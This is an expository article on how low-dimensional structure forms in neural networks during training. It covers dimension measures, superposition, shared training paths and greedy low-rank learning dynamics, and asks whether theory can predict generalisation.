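# How low-dimensional structure forms in neural networks during training, and whether theory can predict generalisation from it

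## What is low-dimensional structure in a neural network, and how is it measured?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often billions, which a training procedure sets from examples. Low-dimensional structure is any pattern in the network that can be described with far fewer numbers than the space containing it has dimensions. For example, ten thousand vectors might all lie close to one plane, or a large matrix might act on only a handful of directions. Such patterns appear in trained networks of many designs, often without anyone having deliberately built them in.

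Low-dimensional structures matter because they may help explain why trained networks generalise, meaning that they perform well on inputs they have never seen. This has long been a puzzle because a modern network usually has more parameters than training examples, so it could fit those examples in countless ways, most of them useless on new data. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets out one prominent explanation, that the training procedure itself favours simple solutions. If that is right, a theory of which simple structure forms might also predict how well the network will generalise.

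### The ingredients

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, objective and learning rule. In the most basic architecture, each layer multiplies an incoming vector by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's outputs are called its activations, and they vary with the input even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

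The objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how badly the outputs match the training answers. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps:

θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size, or learning rate. As η shrinks to zero, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve described by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is called gradient flow. Theorists use it because a differential equation is often easier to solve than the long series of discrete steps used in actual training.

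The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a list of entries, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength σ, called the singular value. For each entry, the matrix takes the part of its input that lies along the input direction, multiplies it by σ and sends it out along the output direction. The input directions are mutually perpendicular, and so are the output directions. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero singular values. Keeping the r entries with the largest singular values and dropping the rest gives the best rank-r approximation, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squared singular values dropped. A full-rank matrix can therefore be very close to a low-rank one, if the dropped singular values are small.

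### Where few dimensions can appear

Low-dimensional structure is most familiar in a network's activations. To measure it, researchers run many inputs through the network, record the activation vector at one layer for each input, and estimate how much of the available space these vectors fill. Weight matrices can also have low-dimensional structure, but the result depends on whether one measures the matrix itself or its change since training began. The network's outputs may also vary along fewer dimensions than there are outputs.

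Low-dimensional structure can also appear in the training path and the loss landscape. The full list of weights can be treated as one point in a space with an axis for every parameter. Training moves this point along a path that may keep to a few directions. The loss landscape over the same space may curve upwards steeply in a few directions and stay flat in all the others.

Linear regression shows both a low-dimensional training path and flat directions in the loss. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and 20 training examples. Balzano and colleagues derive that every gradient is a weighted sum of the 20 input vectors, so gradient descent changes the weights only within the 20-dimensional space those vectors span. The training loss is flat in exactly the other 980 directions, because moving along them changes no prediction on the training data.

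That case shows that a low dimension can come from the number of examples rather than any pattern in them. It can also come from the architecture. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that a language model must score more than fifty thousand tokens (words or word fragments) from a hidden vector of at most a few thousand numbers. The last step is a matrix multiplication, so the scores vary in at most a few thousand independent directions both before and after training, and a theory deserves little credit for predicting this limit.

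A network can easily have one of these kinds of low-dimensional structure without the others. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of adjusting a pre-trained model, adds a low-rank correction to each large weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a correction of rank 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. But as Balzano and colleagues point out, the sum of the correction and the original matrix generally isn't low-rank. Similarly, the weights can move along a straight line, which is a one-dimensional path, even when the difference between the starting and final matrices has full rank.

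In a network without nonlinear functions, low-rank weights produce low-rank activations, but adding nonlinear functions can make the activations high-rank. For example, a layer of 100 ReLU neurons can take a single number x as input, with each neuron switching on at a different value of x. The weight matrix has one column, so its rank is 1, but as x varies, the activations bend at 100 different places and span all 100 dimensions.

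### Counting directions

Rank is the strictest count, and for real data it is nearly useless, since a trace of noise in every direction makes the rank as large as it can be. Most researchers use a softer count, the participation ratio. Take the activations at a layer, subtract their average, and find the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the cloud's principal directions (the SVD supplies these). Then

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

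If D directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is D. Adding a very weak direction raises the rank by one but barely changes the ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) stress this property in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. For weight matrices, *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses the same formula with squared singular values in place of variances.

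Suppose ten directions have variances of 50, 30, 10, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is 100² / 3,516, or about 2.8. The rank is 10, but three directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, so 2.8 seems a fair description.

Another reasonable measure is the effective rank, which uses the entropy of the variances (a measure of how evenly they are spread). *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that it responds more to a long tail of weak directions. For the ten variances above, it is about 3.9. Papers that report "the dimension" of a layer do not always use the same measure. All these measures weight a direction by its variance, whether or not the next layer uses it.

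Sample size is a worse problem in practice. Chun and colleagues show that with P inputs and Q recorded neurons, the measured ratio follows approximately

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

With 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the formula gives about 29 when the true value is 50. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so what they lack is usually inputs. On activations from the language model Llama 3, the uncorrected measure was much too low when there were few inputs, but it still rose and fell across layers in roughly the right pattern. Comparisons between layers are therefore safer than absolute numbers, provided the layers are measured on the same sample.

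### Curved sets

Rank and participation ratio count straight directions. Points spread evenly around a circle in a plane have equal variance along both axes, so their rank and participation ratio are both 2. But a single number, the angle, locates any point on the circle, so its intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set, is 1. The 100 ReLU neurons fed by one number are a more extreme case, because their activations trace a one-dimensional curve through 100 linear dimensions.

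Real models contain such curves. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last break. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages trace a twisting one-dimensional curve, with 95 per cent of their variance inside a six-dimensional subspace. When they overwrote the count within that subspace, the model's line breaks changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the model uses the curve. A straight-line fit alone would have been misleading, because it predicts the count very well (R² of 0.985) even though the model does not store the count along a straight line.

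The manifold hypothesis holds that images, text and other natural data lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, of far lower dimension than the space of raw pixels or symbols. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated that common image datasets have intrinsic dimensions far below their pixel counts. They also found that networks learn the lower-dimensional datasets more easily and generalise better on them. A looser version of the hypothesis allows several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions, perhaps one for each class of image.

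Intrinsic dimension is much harder to measure than to define. It is formally defined by how quickly the share of data within a small radius of a point grows with the radius. On a curve, the share grows in proportion to the radius, and on a surface, in proportion to its square. The usual estimators infer this growth from distances to nearest neighbours. TwoNN, for instance, compares a point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the intrinsic dimension is high.

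There is now good reason to distrust these estimators when they are applied to the layers of a network. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out that nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by at most some fixed factor and so cannot raise the intrinsic dimension of the data. Yet many studies have reported estimates that rise through the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer find the same rise in three language models. The estimates therefore cannot be tracking the true dimension, even with a steady bias. In the early layers, points move away from their near and far neighbours by similar amounts, which pushes the ratio of those distances towards one. The resulting curve of estimates closely resembles the entropy of the variances, so the estimators may largely be measuring how evenly variance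 spreads over straight directions.

The argument is sound, but the older measurements are still useful. Dimension is strictly defined at vanishingly small distances, where a language model's activations have dimension zero because finitely many token sequences give only isolated points. Researchers are interested in the dimension at the scale of the data, which can change between layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that if one coordinate of a surface is stretched far enough, the surface will measure as one-dimensional. By the same logic, a layer that widens a thin ribbon raises its measured dimension. A rising estimate can therefore reflect a real change in shape, though not in the number of coordinates.

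### Few dimensions, many features

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with few dimensions may still hold many features, because a network can represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. This is called superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere, since one active feature looks like faint activity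 in its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and the ReLU can filter out faint signals, so the benefit of representing more features outweighs the interference. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the term "partial representation" for the intermediate regime, in which directions overlap but the network still drops some features.

Features in superposition can overlap much less when the space has many dimensions. By a bound that Liu and colleagues use, 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair with an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of at least 0.015, which is about the typical overlap between two random directions. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in all four families of open language models they analysed. A layer with a participation ratio of 50 can therefore represent more than 50 features. It can also represent fewer,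 because a single feature can occupy several dimensions, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku occupies six.

### What there is to predict

"Predicting generalisation" can mean several things, which we can distinguish using a model with two weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example the two inputs are equal, and the correct output is their common value, so any weights that sum to 1 fit the training data perfectly. The two components of each gradient are equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. It ends at (0.5, 0.5) if it starts from (0, 0), but at (1.5, −0.5) if it starts from (1, −1).

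The most common target is test error on new examples from the same distribution, in which the inputs are still equal. Both models have zero error on these examples.

Now suppose the models are tested on a shifted distribution, where the inputs differ and the correct answer is x₁. Both models make mistakes, and their squared errors are equal on every input. A theory could therefore predict this error exactly without distinguishing between the two models.

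Yet given the input (0, 1), the first model outputs 0.5 and the second −0.5. When the training data are consistent with several behaviours, we can ask which one the model's rule produces, even if none of them counts as correct. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a classifier may have learned to recognise the animal or the background. In the two-weight model, the starting point and the one-dimensional path determine the behaviour, so we can work it out before training begins.

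## What has been observed, and what must a theory explain?

One line of algebra gives the training path of the two-weight model, but the path of a network with millions of weights is much harder to work out. Most of what researchers know about low-dimensional structure in large networks therefore comes from measuring them during or after training. They have found it in the predictions of image classifiers, the weights of large collections of models and the outputs of language models. Other well-known cases are neural collapse, in which a classifier's final features shrink to one point per class, with the points evenly spaced, and the straight directions along which language models represent many concepts. Another is the low-dimensional training paths of networks that grok, meaning that their test accuracy jumps long after they have fitted the training data.

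Some of these measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because the method of measurement can produce a low dimension by itself.

### Predictions during training

In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They varied the architecture, network size, optimiser (the version of gradient descent), learning rate, random starting weights and several other settings. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models to compare.

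Networks with different architectures have different sets of weights, so Mao and colleagues compared predictions instead. A classifier gives ten probabilities for each image, of which nine are free because they must sum to 1. Its predictions on 50,000 images therefore make up one point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two networks P and Q is

d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

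where N is the number of images, and pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c for image n. If they agree on an image, the inner sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

The researchers then used a variant of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the structure in the distances, as measured by explained stress, and 50 captured 98 per cent. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63 and 95 per cent.

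Part of this comes from the set-up. Nearly all the networks start close to one point, where every class has equal probability, and those that train well end close to another, where the correct labels have all the probability. But the set-up doesn't explain why they didn't spread out in between, where thousands of directions were available. Mao and colleagues suggest that all the networks fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. To support this, they built a coordinate system from four points: the start, the end, and two averages of networks at an early and a late stage. After they excluded the models far from the main manifold, this system preserved the distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original analysis.

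The researchers also fitted some networks to random labels before real training, so that they started from very different points, but their paths soon merged with those of the other networks. Architecture affected the path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size (the number of examples per update). A residual network (a common design for images) with 43.9 million parameters followed much the same path as one with 0.3 million, but moved along it faster.

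Mao and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data, some with inputs that varied mainly along a few directions and some with inputs that varied equally along all of them. Ten dimensions captured 87 per cent of the stress in both cases, so low-dimensional inputs can't be the whole explanation. Such inputs did, however, make paths from very different starting points converge quickly.

Networks on the shared manifold differ in how well they generalise. The median test error was 9.6 per cent for the large residual networks and 39.7 per cent for fully connected ones, whose architecture does not take account of image layout. To predict generalisation, a theory would have to predict where on the manifold each network ends up.

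### Why one path always looks low-dimensional

Researchers have often applied PCA to the weights of a single network as it trains and found that one or two components account for most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that this would happen even if the weights moved at random.

They considered a walk that takes n random steps in a space with far more than n dimensions, so that the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. For a long walk, the share of the variance in the k-th principal component is

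6 / (π²k²)

The first component therefore holds about 61 per cent, the second 15 per cent and the third 7 per cent. The participation ratio for these shares is exactly 2.5, even though the walk never repeats a direction.

This happens because each position is the sum of all the steps so far, so positions close in time are close in space and early positions are far from late ones. The first principal component captures the slowest part of this change. The walk traces half a cosine wave along the first component, a full one along the second, and so on. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined a residual network training on ImageNet, a large image dataset, and found that the variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. A low-dimensional picture of one network's weights over time is therefore poor evidence that training needs only a few directions.

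The artefact doesn't explain the shared manifold of predictions. Three dimensions would explain about 92 per cent of the stress for a single random walk, more than the 76 per cent that Mao and colleagues found. But unrelated walks in a high-dimensional space go in unrelated directions, so three dimensions would capture almost nothing of thousands of walks pooled. The weights do look like unrelated walks in this respect. When Mao and colleagues pooled the weights of one configuration trained from different random starts, the share of variance in the top few components fell in proportion to the number of starts.

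### Large gradients without progress

Other researchers studied the gradient instead of the path. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes the curvature of the loss, and its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that after a short period of training the gradient lies mostly in the subspace spanned by a few of these eigenvectors, about as many as there are classes in the data. This subspace then changes slowly. They suggested that learning might happen mostly in this subspace.

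Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, tested the idea by changing the updates. When they kept only the part of each update inside this dominant subspace, the training loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, training worked about as well as before, although they had thrown away most of the update. They saw similar behaviour at large learning rates and with several other optimisers.

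An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 50x² + ½y², which is 100 times as steeply curved in x as in y, and start from x = 0.1 and y = 1. The gradient is (100x, y) = (10, 1), so 99 per cent of its squared length lies along x. With a learning rate of 0.02, each step changes x to −x, so x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 for ever, while y shrinks by 2 per cent per step. All the reduction in loss therefore comes from y, even though the gradient lies almost entirely along x. If we keep only the x part of the update, the loss never falls, and if we remove that part, y shrinks exactly as before.

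Successful training within a subspace is also weak evidence. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how much a small change in the starting weights alters the final weights. In its experiments, training made no progress when confined to the "bulk" directions, along which such a change passes through training almost unaltered. But it reached about the usual test loss when confined to roughly 750 of the directions in which changes grow, and also when confined to roughly 1,000 of those in which they shrink, so neither set was necessary.

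### Weights shared between models

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, claim that networks with the same architecture tend to use the same few directions in each layer, even when trained on different tasks. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including about 500 vision transformers from a public repository and 500 LoRA corrections to one language model, Mistral-7B. For each layer, they stacked the weight matrices of all the models, subtracted an average and used the SVD to find the most widely shared directions.

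They then replaced the weights of the vision transformers with approximations built from 16 shared directions per layer. Average accuracy fell only from 94.4 to 94.1 per cent. On five models not used to find the directions, it fell from 91.3 to 87.8 per cent. For the LoRA corrections, performance was far worse when they used the leftover directions instead of the top ones, so the top directions matter to what those models compute.

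The two groups measured different things, so this need not conflict with what Mao and colleagues found about weights. Suppose a layer's weight matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and, in every model, all the columns lie in the same 16-dimensional subspace. Each model's matrix is still described by 16,000 numbers, 16 for each column. Hundreds of models could therefore share the subspace exactly while their weights had nothing else in common.

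A more serious worry is that many of the models also share a starting point. All the Mistral corrections adjust the same base model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of one pre-trained network. They could share directions because of that common origin, rather than because training generally tends to find them. Networks trained from scratch are a better test. Kaushik and colleagues report that nine such residual networks kept 77.9 per cent accuracy on unseen tasks after projection, against 81.0 per cent originally. But nine is a small sample, and it scores low on their own measure of whether a collection is good enough to estimate a shared subspace. Their theorem gives conditions under which such a subspace can be estimated accurately, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that one exists.

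Training only the coefficients of the shared directions also lowers accuracy on some new tasks. In a vision transformer, training about 10,000 of these coefficients instead of all 86 million weights reduced accuracy on a dataset of flower photographs from 98.8 to 90.1 per cent, which means about eight times as many errors.

### Outputs of language models

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied only models' outputs, not their weights or activations. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. The researchers took about 10,000 opening passages and 10,000 continuations from Wikipedia. They built a matrix with a row for each opening and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. Each entry is the model's logit for that token after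 the opening and the continuation, minus the average logit over all tokens. To keep the matrix manageable, they used only 50 likely tokens per continuation.

The singular values of this matrix approximately follow a power law, σᵢ ≈ C·i^(−α). The exponent α was slightly above 0.5 for most models tested, and about 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model.

The value 0.5 matters because the squared error of the best rank-r approximation is C²·Σ i^(−2α), summed over the dropped singular values. If α is above 0.5, this sum stays finite however large the matrix grows, so a fixed rank is enough for a given relative accuracy. If α is below 0.5, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Golowich and colleagues could not build the matrix of all possible texts, but the exponent barely changed between the full matrix they did build and smaller parts of it.

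However, an exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. In the limit of a very large matrix, the squared error falls in proportion to r^(−0.072), so halving it takes about 15,000 times as many directions. This is a much weaker form of low rank than the 16 directions per layer that Kaushik and colleagues report.

But the structure can be used to generate text. The researchers expressed one prompt as a weighted sum of other, unrelated prompts, then generated text by combining the model's outputs on those prompts. The continuations were coherent and closer to the model's own predictions than those of several baselines, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The method worked even when the other prompts were random strings of tokens, though less accurately.

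Training creates this structure. In an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b, α was about 0.374, below the threshold. The error of a low-rank approximation (measured on the predicted probabilities) dropped sharply early in training, then rose slowly for the rest of the run. Golowich and colleagues also report that the structure doesn't follow from the limit that a language model's last layer places on the scores for a single next token.

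### Agreement between representations

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge, even between image models and text models. If so, a theory of low-dimensional structure would have to explain why such different training leads to similar representations. But whether they converge depends on how one measures similarity.

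Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways in which larger models can look more similar by chance. Wider networks can score higher on centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in another. Even unrelated representations score above zero on CKA, and the score grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Deeper networks can also score higher because they have more pairs of layers, and researchers often report the best match over all pairs.

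To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would usually produce. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a different measure, the number of an input's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

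*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up two differences between CKA and the neighbour count. CKA is global rather than local, and it compares amounts of similarity rather than only which inputs are related. After separating the two, the paper finds that agreement about which inputs are related grows with capability at both local and global scales, even after correction. Agreement about distances is much weaker. Both papers therefore find some real convergence, but neither finds strong evidence that networks converge on the same distances.

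### Six requirements for a theory

These findings and their pitfalls suggest six questions that a full theory should answer. Answers are most useful if researchers can derive them before training the network.

1. Which directions form, and how many? The number alone is a weak test, since even a random walk has a participation ratio of 2.5 and the architecture can limit the rank. A theory should identify the directions themselves from the architecture, data, objective and learning rule. It fails if the trained network's main directions are different ones, even if it got the number right.

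2. When do they form? A theory should give the order in which directions appear, and roughly how long each takes. Observing them in another order would count against it. So would the history of OLMo-1b, if the theory implied that a network's outputs only ever become simpler during training, or only more complex.

3. Why do separate runs share them? The cause might be the data, the architecture or a common starting point, and researchers can test each by removing it. For example, if a theory put the shared path of predictions down entirely to a common start, then the networks that Mao and colleagues first fitted to random labels should have stayed apart. A theory must also predict what the runs share, because they can agree in their predictions or nearest neighbours and still differ in their weights or distances.

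4. How do the data, architecture and optimiser change them? A theory based only on the data would predict the same path for fully connected and convolutional networks, which is wrong. The best test is to change one factor at a time. A theory is in trouble if the structure changes when it shouldn't, or stays the same when it should change.

5. Does the network's function depend on them? Large variance or a large gradient isn't enough, as the experiments of Song and colleagues show. Researchers need to remove the directions, or keep only those directions, and see what happens to training or to the network's outputs. If removing them makes no difference, the theory has described a by-product.

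6. What do they imply for new inputs? Suppose two networks match in every respect that a theory treats as relevant, but one makes many more errors on new data. The theory is then missing whatever separates them. Matching errors would not be enough to vindicate it, either, as the two-weight model showed.

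## Why does gradient descent often learn one direction at a time?

We know exactly which directions form, and when, in linear networks, a very simple kind of network with several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training dynamics of these networks in 2014. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁ and then multiplies the result by a matrix W₂. A single matrix W = W₂W₁ would give the same output, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can compute.

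If the starting weights are small, gradient descent learns one direction at a time, the strongest first, with plateaus in between. Researchers call this greedy low-rank learning, or saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

### Solving the two-layer network

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives a compact version of the derivation. It assumes whitened inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The training data then matter only through the input-output correlation matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the examples, where y is the correct output. Apart from a constant, the squared-error loss is half the sum of the squared entries of W − C, so training has to turn W into C.

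Each entry in the SVD of C is a mode, with singular value s. The derivation also assumes that the starting weights are aligned, meaning that the network already handles each mode in a separate channel. The first layer multiplies the signal in that channel by some number u, and the second multiplies it by v. Gradient flow then gives

du/dt = v(s − uv)
dv/dt = u(s − uv)

The mode's strength in the network is a = uv, and training should bring it to s. By the product rule, da/dt = (u² + v²)(s − a). The last assumption is that the weights are balanced, so that u = v at the start. The two equations keep u² − v² constant, so u and v stay equal, and u² + v² is just 2a. Therefore

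da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. If the mode starts at strength a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

and the mode reaches half its final strength at time

t(half) = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

Suppose C has three modes, with s = 4, 1 and 0.25, and each starts at a₀ = 0.001.

| | s = 4 | s = 1 | s = 0.25 |
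|---|---|---|---|
| Half-rise time | 1.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| Strength at time 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Strength at time 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Strength at time 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At time 2 the matrix W has three non-zero singular values, but two are so small that W effectively has rank one. At time 6 it effectively has rank two. Someone who knew C and the starting weights could have calculated every value in the table before training.

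Small random weights come close to satisfying the alignment assumption after a short time. While the weights are tiny, their components along a mode grow roughly as e^(st). By time 1 in the example, the components along the strongest mode have grown about 41-fold and those along the second only 2.7-fold. The weights therefore turn towards the strongest mode before the network's output has changed much, which researchers call silent alignment.

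### Saddles and plateaus

The logistic equation has two resting points, a = 0 (the mode is absent) and a = s (the mode is complete). A network with three modes therefore has eight resting points, one for each combination of absent and complete modes. Only the one with all three modes complete is a minimum of the loss. The other seven are saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

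Training from small weights starts near the saddle with no modes, then passes near the saddle with only the strongest mode, and then near the saddle with the strongest two. Progress is slow near each saddle because a missing mode grows at a rate proportional to its current strength, which is still tiny. In the example, the loss starts about 8.5 above its minimum, then drops to a plateau about 0.5 above it and another about 0.03 above it.

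These steps are distinct only if the singular values are well separated. A mode takes about 2.2/s to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength. Modes with s = 4 and s = 3.9 reach half strength at times 1.04 and 1.06, but each takes more than half a unit of time to rise, so the network learns them practically together. Separating them by the length of one rise would require an a₀ of around 10⁻⁷⁴. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with the theory if C has many closely spaced singular values.

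### Starting scale, depth and weight decay

Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateaus without slowing the rises. If a₀ is a thousand times smaller, the modes in the example reach half strength at 1.9, 6.9 and 24.9. If a₀ is 0.2, the first two modes reach half strength at 0.4 and 0.7, and the third starts at 80 per cent of its final value, so the steps overlap. Very large starting weights can put a network in the lazy regime, where its internal features barely change.

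For whitened inputs, gradient descent learns strong modes first entirely because the layers are multiplied together. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, which makes strong modes grow faster and faster. With a single layer, a mode's strength a follows da/dt = s − a, and every mode reaches half its final strength s at time 0.69, whatever the value of s.

With three layers, each of strength w in a given channel, the equation becomes dw/dt = w²(s − w³), and the wait is roughly 1/(s·w₀). If each layer starts at w₀ = 0.032, which corresponds to a₀ = 0.001 in the two-layer network, the half-rise time is about 8 for s = 4 and 31 for s = 1, compared with 1.0 and 3.5 for two layers. Halving w₀ roughly doubles the three-layer waits but adds only 0.2 to the two-layer wait for s = 4 and 0.7 for s = 1.

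Without further help, low rank is only a stage in all these networks, because W eventually reaches C. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step, can make it permanent. If we subtract λu from du/dt and λv from dv/dt, the two-layer equation becomes

da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a)

Modes with s below λ never grow, and the others stop at s − λ. With λ = 0.5, the three modes in the example end at 3.5, 0.5 and 0, so the final matrix has rank two.

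### Networks with nonlinear functions

Close to zero, a smooth activation function is almost a straight line, so a nonlinear network with tiny weights at first behaves much like a linear one. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, use this to calculate how long the first plateau lasts. They let the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at an ordinary scale. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

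- 1/Γ if r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more

Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging yx over the data. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor, so a ten-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic wait, like the two-layer linear network.

The theorem covers gradient flow on squared error in a fully connected network with one output. The activation function must be smooth, pass through the origin and slope upwards there. These conditions allow tanh and GELU but not ReLU. The inputs must have zero mean and no very heavy tails, and Γ must not be zero.

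Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula by fitting its constant at one starting scale and predicting the escape times at others. In one experiment, a single measurement on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, was enough to predict escape times for other targets and starting scales on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also compared Γ with four other summaries of the target's strength. Predictions from Γ were wrong by 0.8 per cent on average, and those from the next best summary by about 10 per cent. This is a good result for prediction before training, since Γ is computed directly from the data.

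However, the same theorem limits where we should expect greedy learning. Suppose a target contains two features, along perpendicular input directions, with strengths 3 and 1. If the network has a separate output for each feature, C has two modes and the network learns them in turn. But if a single output gives their sum, the average of yx is one vector, with components 3 and 1 along the two directions. Rawal and DeWeese prove that in such cases both features emerge together, in a fixed ratio, during the first escape. They do not analyse later stages, in which the network could still learn directions one at a time.

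Two other theories address the later stages. Kunin and colleagues (2025) developed one of them, alternating gradient flows, for two-layer networks with small starting weights. As Rawal and DeWeese describe it, training alternates between slow periods in which neurons turn towards useful features and fast periods in which neurons grow. The theory predicts the order, timing and size of these bursts of growth.

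Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) proposed an explanation that covers linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. It uses invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once exactly inside them. For example, if all the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron are zero, their gradients are zero too, so the network keeps behaving as if it had one neuron fewer. Training that starts close to such a set can stay near it for a long time before moving to a set that allows a more complex function.

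### Few directions, but not necessarily in sequence

A network can also train within a small subspace without learning its directions one by one. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about subspaces for two-layer networks trained on squared error. The theorem requires whitened inputs, a smooth activation function, a fixed second layer, small and mutually perpendicular starting weights, and fewer than half as many outputs as input dimensions.

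Xu and colleagues use the starting weights and the first gradient to construct a block with 2K input directions within the first weight matrix. They bound how much the rest of the matrix can change at each step. The bound is small if the gradient has only K strong directions and these stay close to where they began. In simulations that met the theorem's assumptions, the block accounted for almost all the change in the weights.

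In another experiment, they trained several deeper networks on artificial data with 32 input dimensions and four classes. The 24 middle directions of the first layer changed slowly with smooth activation functions, but noticeably more with ReLU and similar functions. The result therefore depends on smoothness, though this is a mild condition for networks that use GELU.

The small dimension here comes largely from the number of outputs. In a two-layer linear network with K outputs, the gradient of the first layer has rank at most K because it passes back through only K outputs. The theorem shows how much of this limit still holds with a smooth nonlinearity. It also identifies the subspace in advance, but not the order in which the network learns the directions inside it.

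### The data as a rival explanation

Real inputs vary far more in some directions than in others, which is another possible source of low-dimensional structure, and whitening removes it. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, argue that this uneven variation is the main reason networks follow low-dimensional paths through the space of predictions. They are largely the same group that found the shared path described earlier, and they now report that simple linear models, fitted to raw pixels or to a fixed transformation of the images, follow similar paths to deep networks. A map of prediction space built from the linear models alone also represents the deep ones well.

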